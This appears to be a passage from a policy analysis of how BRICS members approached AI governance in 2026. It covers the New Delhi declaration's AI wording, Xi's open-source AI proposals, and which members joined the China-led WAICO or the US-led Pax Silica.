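Most of this list follows the headings of the AI Impact Summit declaration, which include democratising AI resources, secure and trusted systems, science and economic growth. India seems to have carried its summit's agenda into the BRICS text. The ministers also congratulated India on the summit, acknowledged China's annual AI conference in Shanghai, and committed to implementing the Rio AI statement.

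The leaders' declaration kept some of this language. Zhang (2026) reports in *BRICS leaders adopt joint declaration at summit in New Delhi* that the leaders recognised that AI "presents immense opportunities to stimulate economic growth and sustainable development for all". The May document has the same sentence with "opportunity" in the singular. According to the Japan Times summary, the leaders also called for international cooperation on the accessibility, safety, security, inclusiveness and reliability of AI, the same five qualities in the same order as in the May document.

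In Rio, too, the leaders had presented AI as an opportunity for development, but they then turned to governance, placing the UN at its core and warning about fragmentation. India's paragraph in May moved from opportunity to cooperation and referred to the UN only indirectly, by promising to implement the Rio statement. The BRICS New Delhi Declaration reaffirms "the central role of the UN in the international system" in paragraph 7, which is about world affairs in general. The wording on AI that was carried over from May to September suits India well, because cooperation on access and safety doesn't require new rules at home.

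The 140-point declaration endorses India-led initiatives on financial risk, AI and big-cat conservation, according to Outlook India's *New Delhi Declaration Adopted At BRICS Summit 2026* (2026). The AI initiative is probably the February summit. IANS reports that the leaders also welcomed work on a shared repository of digital public infrastructure and on pilot projects. This work is another Indian priority, and it is more practical than most of what BRICS has agreed on AI.

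On Saturday, 12 September, Xi proposed a "Brics Initiative on Artificial Intelligence Empowering New Industrialisation", according to Hindustan Times' *China will lead creation of open source AI for Brics* (2026). On Sunday he added five more proposals, the first of which was a BRICS open-source AI community. China would lead its creation, support work on large language models, and run seminars and training courses, according to a post by the Chinese embassy's spokesperson cited in ChinaTechNews's *AI To Smart Manufacturing* (2026). Xi also invited BRICS members to join WAICO.

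The other four proposals matter for AI too. *Xi proposes open-source AI, manufacturing push* (Raj, 2026) lists a BRICS cloud platform, Chinese help with smart factories and their technical standards, and an alliance of engineers with mutual recognition of professional standards. A member that accepted the whole package could end up running Chinese models on a Chinese-backed cloud, in factories built to standards China helped write. Each part might be useful on its own, but together they could make the member dependent on one supplier, which India tries to avoid.

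The leaders did not explicitly endorse Xi's AI proposal in the declaration, but the timing makes it doubtful that this was a refusal. They adopted the declaration on Saturday, according to The Pioneer's *BRICS adopts New Delhi Declaration as Modi seeks stronger Global South role* (2026), and Xi announced the open-source community on Sunday. Negotiators may have known about it beforehand and left it out, or China may never have asked to include it. China also said it would lead the community itself, so it may not need the whole group's approval to start.

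India had not yet responded on the day of the announcement, according to Jagran's Hindi report *BRICS को AI का ओपन सोर्स देगा चीन* (2026). Modi's speeches suggest some caution. On Saturday he called for equal participation in setting international rules for AI and other critical technologies, and said the Global South should be a "rule shaper" and no longer a "rule follower". This demand is most obviously aimed at American companies and officials, but it could also apply to an organisation that China designed.

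On Sunday Modi warned against the "weaponisation of technology and critical minerals" (quoted in Dash, 2026, *BRICS Summit 2026*). He named neither the United States nor China, but the phrase could apply to either. The United States restricts the sale of advanced chips, and China restricted exports of rare-earth minerals and magnets in 2025, which left Indian carmakers short of parts.

Hindustan Times' *Xi's open-source AI pitch* (2026) presents the February summit as India's proposal for a path between Washington and Beijing. An editorial in The Hindu, summarised in BRICS Information Sharing & Exchanging Platform's *AI Cooperation*, is more favourable to China's proposal, arguing that open-source collaboration can reduce dependence on unpredictable American policy and that countries need cheap, broad cooperation to spread defensive uses of AI. India could plausibly combine the two approaches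 by using Chinese open models where they help and staying out of arrangements that China controls.

Modi also proposed a way to continue BRICS initiatives when the chair changes each January. A secure digital repository would record who is responsible for each decision, the time allowed and the progress made. If members applied this to AI, it would supply a responsible body and a deadline, which the Rio statement lacks. He wanted a separate ten-point plan for reforming global governance to be ready before the next summit.

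Members still agree most easily on access. On 27 October 2026, members of BRICS parliaments meeting in New Delhi supported equitable access to AI for the Global South, according to IANS's *BRICS meet backs agenda for sustainable growth, equitable access to AI* (2026). China will chair BRICS from January 2027 and prepare the drafts. Chinese state media have suggested that AI will be one of its themes, so the open-source community may well return as a proposed paragraph, which India would have to accept, amend or block.

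## Which AI alliances have the members joined, and where do the newer members stand?

Since the Rio summit, most BRICS members have joined one of two new groups that deal with AI. Seven have signed up to the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China initiated and hosts in Shanghai. India and the United Arab Emirates have joined Pax Silica, a US-led group that cooperates on supply chains for chips and AI. Egypt and Saudi Arabia appear to be in neither.

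### WAICO

Premier Li Qiang proposed the organisation at Shanghai's World AI Conference on 26 July 2025 (China Daily, *China proposes global cooperation body on AI*, 2025). For almost a year, no country formally announced that it would join (AsiaOne, *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body*, 2026). On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 states signed the founding agreement in Shanghai, and eight more countries followed within about two weeks. Iran's ambassador to China signed on 31 July (Fudan University, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*, 2026). On 9 November, a spokesman for China's Foreign Ministry said there were 38 founding members but did not name the newest, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai (2026).

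WAICO is an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026). SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, reports in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) that WAICO has a Council, which makes decisions and can admit observers and set up working groups, and a Secretariat, which carries out the decisions. SESEC adds that the organisation was still settling its leadership in August.

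Signing a treaty of this kind normally shows that a government intends to join, and ratifying it makes it binding on the state. China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, and the Foreign Ministry spokesman said China was the first to do so. The other six BRICS signatories had therefore not ratified it by then.

According to SESEC, WAICO's three priorities are to build AI capacity in developing countries, match countries that need AI projects with those that can supply them, and support the UN's work. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), published by the RCC, a regional communications body to which Russia and Kazakhstan belong, adds harmonising technical standards and supporting open-source AI. These are tasks for the organisation, and neither account mentions a duty on members to license models, test them or report accidents.

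President Xi Jinping made more concrete promises at the conference the next day. China will offer developing countries 5,000 AI training places over five years and set up centres for applying AI with several blocs, including BRICS, according to a summary by Caixin Global. It will also deploy a Chinese weather-warning system in 30 countries.

### Pax Silica

The United States, Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom signed the Pax Silica Declaration in Washington in December 2025. By August 2026 it had 25 signatories. *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026), a timeline by the Washington think tank ITIF, describes the declaration's purpose as securing the supply chains behind AI, from critical minerals and energy to semiconductors and data centres. Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration*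 (2026) describes the aim more bluntly as reducing global dependence on China.

Pax Silica rests on a political declaration and has no founding treaty comparable to WAICO's. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) describes the EU's signature as a commitment to work with partners on AI and supply chain security. This wording is about as loose as most BRICS language. But Pax Silica has some money and projects. At a summit in June 2026, American officials announced $50 million for an application meant to speed up shipments of goods that the AI industry needs.

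At the same summit, 35 countries signed a separate statement on AI opportunities. It favours pro-growth policies over strict regulation, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). The signatories also agreed to explore exporting complete AI systems together, according to Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement*. The UAE and Bahrain both signed. Pax Silica had not admitted Bahrain, so signing the statement does not prove membership in Pax Silica.

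In November 2026 ten members went further and signed the San Francisco Declaration, which aims to stop unauthorised transfer or misuse of sensitive technology. India and the UAE were among the ten, according to *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026). Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) reports that the declaration sets up five working groups but imposes no immediate trade restrictions. Al-Monitor's *Middle East allies join US AI pact* (2026) interprets it as part of a broader American push to rely less on China.

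This is hard to reconcile with the Rio AI statement, in which India and the UAE joined a warning against barriers to AI supply chains. The United States already restricts sales of advanced chips to China, so "unauthorised" buyers may well include Chinese ones. That would weaken any argument that stopping theft and smuggling creates no barrier to honest trade.

### Who is in which group

The table gives the position as reported by November 2026. WAICO's membership list dates from August, apart from the unnamed 38th member.

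| BRICS member | WAICO | Pax Silica |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Founding signatory | No |
| Russia | Founding signatory | No |
| India | Not on the August list | Yes, since February 2026 |
| China | Founding signatory, ratified in November 2026 | No |
| South Africa | Founding signatory | No |
| Egypt | Not on the August list | No reported accession |
| Ethiopia | Founding signatory | No |
| Iran | Signed on 31 July 2026 | No |
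| United Arab Emirates | Not on the August list | Yes, since January 2026 |
| Indonesia | Founding signatory | No reported accession |
| Saudi Arabia (BRICS membership in doubt) | Not on the August list | No reported accession; in talks in January 2026 |

Six of the ten BRICS partner countries are also on the August list: Belarus, Cuba, Kazakhstan, Malaysia, Uzbekistan and Vietnam.

### How much membership shows

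Kazakhstan is the best evidence that the two groups are not opposing camps. In late June 2026, the American official in charge of Pax Silica announced that Kazakhstan would sign the declaration that week, and also announced plans for a joint economic zone there to protect mineral supplies. Three weeks later, Kazakhstan's deputy prime minister signed the WAICO agreement in Shanghai. President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev offered to host WAICO's regional office for Central Asia. Kazakhstan has good reasons to join both groups because it has minerals that the United States wants and shares a long border with China. Indonesia has said that the two groups need not conflict.

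Joining a group is weak evidence that a country is loyal to the group's leader. Brazil, for example, helped found WAICO but also belongs to the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, which the G7 launched and the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, now hosts. India's absence from WAICO is somewhat more informative, because SESEC reports that any state can join and Xi personally invited BRICS members in New Delhi. India could join later, but so far it has chosen to stay out.

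Seven BRICS members have signed up to WAICO, which Caixin Global places outside the UN system. All seven had already accepted the Rio warning against duplicating global efforts on AI, and joining WAICO may be inconsistent with it.

WAICO's defenders can reasonably reply that the agreement follows the UN Charter, that supporting the UN is one of the organisation's priorities, and that Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing. He called WAICO a "natural development" of the AI initiative Xi proposed in 2023, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). The Rio leaders had also left room for "complementary" frameworks. But Guterres's remark, at least as the Chinese state agency quoted it, describes the organisation's origins and gives the UN no control over it. In the same speech, he said that a handful of countries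 could not govern AI.

Whether WAICO duplicates the UN's work probably depends on the task. Guterres said that more than 20 countries had joined a UN network for AI capacity-building and that the UN would soon propose a development fund. WAICO will offer training too, but a second offer of training does a ministry little harm. A WAICO technical standard that conflicted with an existing one, however, would add to the fragmentation the Rio leaders wanted to avoid. SESEC notes that most WAICO members have limited technical capabilities and leaves open whether they will adopt Chinese-led standards.

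There is little evidence on this yet because WAICO is only a few months old. Clearer evidence will come when it publishes a standard or its members disagree with China about one.

### The UAE and Saudi Arabia: American chips

The UAE wants to be a place where the world trains and runs AI models. It has cheap energy, large state funds and a family of open models called Falcon, but it does not make advanced chips. It buys them from American companies, which need their government's permission to export the best ones. Gulf News' *Major move* reports that the country has a multibillion-dollar deal for one of the world's largest data-centre hubs, in Abu Dhabi, using American technology.

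The chips come with conditions. American officials worried for years that Chinese companies might gain access to them through the Gulf. G42, Abu Dhabi's main AI company, removed Chinese equipment from its systems before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. Middle East AI News reports that in February 2026 G42 proposed a system to continuously verify where its American chips are, who controls them and whether each use is authorised. The company offered it as a model for other Pax Silica countries.

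This is hard to reconcile with a strict reading of digital sovereignty. The UAE has evidently decided to accept some outside supervision in exchange for the hardware, and that choice has benefited it. In 2026 the United States relaxed its chip curbs for the UAE because of the Emirates' support in the Iran conflict, according to a headline in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*. Membership of Pax Silica probably helped too.

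Saudi Arabia has much the same interest. In May 2025 it launched Humain, a state-owned company that builds data centres and models, and in November 2025 the United States authorised exports of advanced Nvidia chips to both Humain and G42. The kingdom was not part of Pax Silica in January 2026, although the American official responsible had just held a first round of talks with Riyadh. It may see less need to join because it already has a bilateral AI partnership with Washington. Scene Now's *Saudi Arabia Joins Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the kingdom joined the OECD-hosted partnership in June 2026. SESEC describes WAICO as that partnership's counterpart for developing countries, so the kingdom has so far moved closer to the Western institutions on AI.

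### Russia and Iran: AI under sanctions

Russia wants to supply AI to other countries as well as use it. President Vladimir Putin warned in 2023 against a Western monopoly in AI and complained that the training of foreign models ignored Russian culture. Russian companies have their own language models, chiefly Sberbank's GigaChat and Yandex's YandexGPT. In December 2024 Putin announced an international alliance of AI associations with partners from BRICS and elsewhere. The alliance grew out of the plan that the BRICS communications ministers had "noted" a few months earlier.

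Russia, like China, promotes its AI as a way to be independent of American companies. But China has stronger models and more money, and export controls limit Russia's access to advanced chips. At the turn of 2025, Putin told his government and Sberbank to cooperate more closely with China on AI. Russia is a founding member of WAICO, which is based in China, Russia's main competitor for these customers. Russia probably has more to gain there from Chinese technology than from selling its own.

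Iran has fewer options because American sanctions keep it from buying advanced chips legally, and OpenAI and other American companies do not offer their services there. Open models therefore matter more to Iran than to almost any other member. In 2024 the government created a national AI organisation, and in 2025 it presented a prototype of a domestic AI platform built on open-source software.

This makes WAICO an easy choice for Iran, but the organisation can't lift sanctions. A Chinese company that sold Iran restricted hardware could still lose access to American customers and banks. WAICO offers training, standards work and open models, which carry less of that risk.

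### Indonesia, South Africa, Egypt and Ethiopia: building capacity

Indonesia published a draft national AI roadmap for consultation in August 2025. It covers skills, computing infrastructure, research and ethics, and proposes a sovereign fund to help pay for them. This fits the "capacity before compliance" position its minister took in Geneva. Indonesia needs foreign investment for the plan and would lose by ruling out either Chinese or American suppliers, which may explain why it plays down any conflict between the two groups.

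South Africa cares more about safety rules than most WAICO founders do. Its communications department published a national AI policy framework in August 2024 whose pillars include skills, infrastructure, safety, fairness, transparency and human control of the technology. As chair of the G20 in 2025, South Africa also promoted an initiative to widen access to computing power and training in Africa. President Cyril Ramaphosa's New Delhi proposal for mandatory incident reports goes well beyond WAICO's published priorities. South Africa could press for this requirement inside WAICO, but nobody has yet reported that it has done so.

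The second edition of Egypt's national AI strategy, launched in January 2025, aims for 30,000 AI specialists and more than 250 AI companies by 2030. Xi's 5,000 training places, which all developing countries would share over five years, are few by comparison. Egypt may see little urgency in joining WAICO, which it could do at any time. Its absence doesn't clearly mean that it is keeping its distance from China.

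Ethiopia founded a national AI institute in 2020, and its cabinet approved an AI policy in 2024, but roughly half of its people still have no electricity. Its many languages are another obstacle, because developers have far less text in Amharic or Oromo than in English to train models on. The Rio demands for datasets, skills and affordable infrastructure are more pressing for Ethiopia than how to regulate the most advanced models. The training and open models that WAICO offers address some of these needs, but its published priorities do not include funding for power lines.

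### The dispute between Iran and the UAE

The most serious split among the newer members in 2026 was over the war with Iran, not AI. The United States and Israel attacked Iran at the end of February, and Iran retaliated against targets in the Gulf, including in the UAE. Iran and the UAE both belong to BRICS, so under the consensus rule either could block any sentence about the war in a joint statement.

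That is why the foreign ministers' meeting in May produced only a chair's statement, which does not need every member to agree to each line. But at the September summit, Iran and the UAE both accepted the wording of the BRICS New Delhi Declaration.

The AI wording that the leaders carried over from May to September also suggests that the quarrel between Iran and the UAE was not about AI. If it had been, the wording would probably have changed more.

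The war still indirectly affected the positions of the UAE and Iran on AI. The National's *At the US Institute of Peace, the US announced new initiatives* (2026) reports that the American official in charge of the Pax Silica summit in June praised the UAE's courage in a "trying time". He also announced the first three-way economic dialogue between the United States, Israel and the UAE. Five weeks later, Iran signed up to WAICO.
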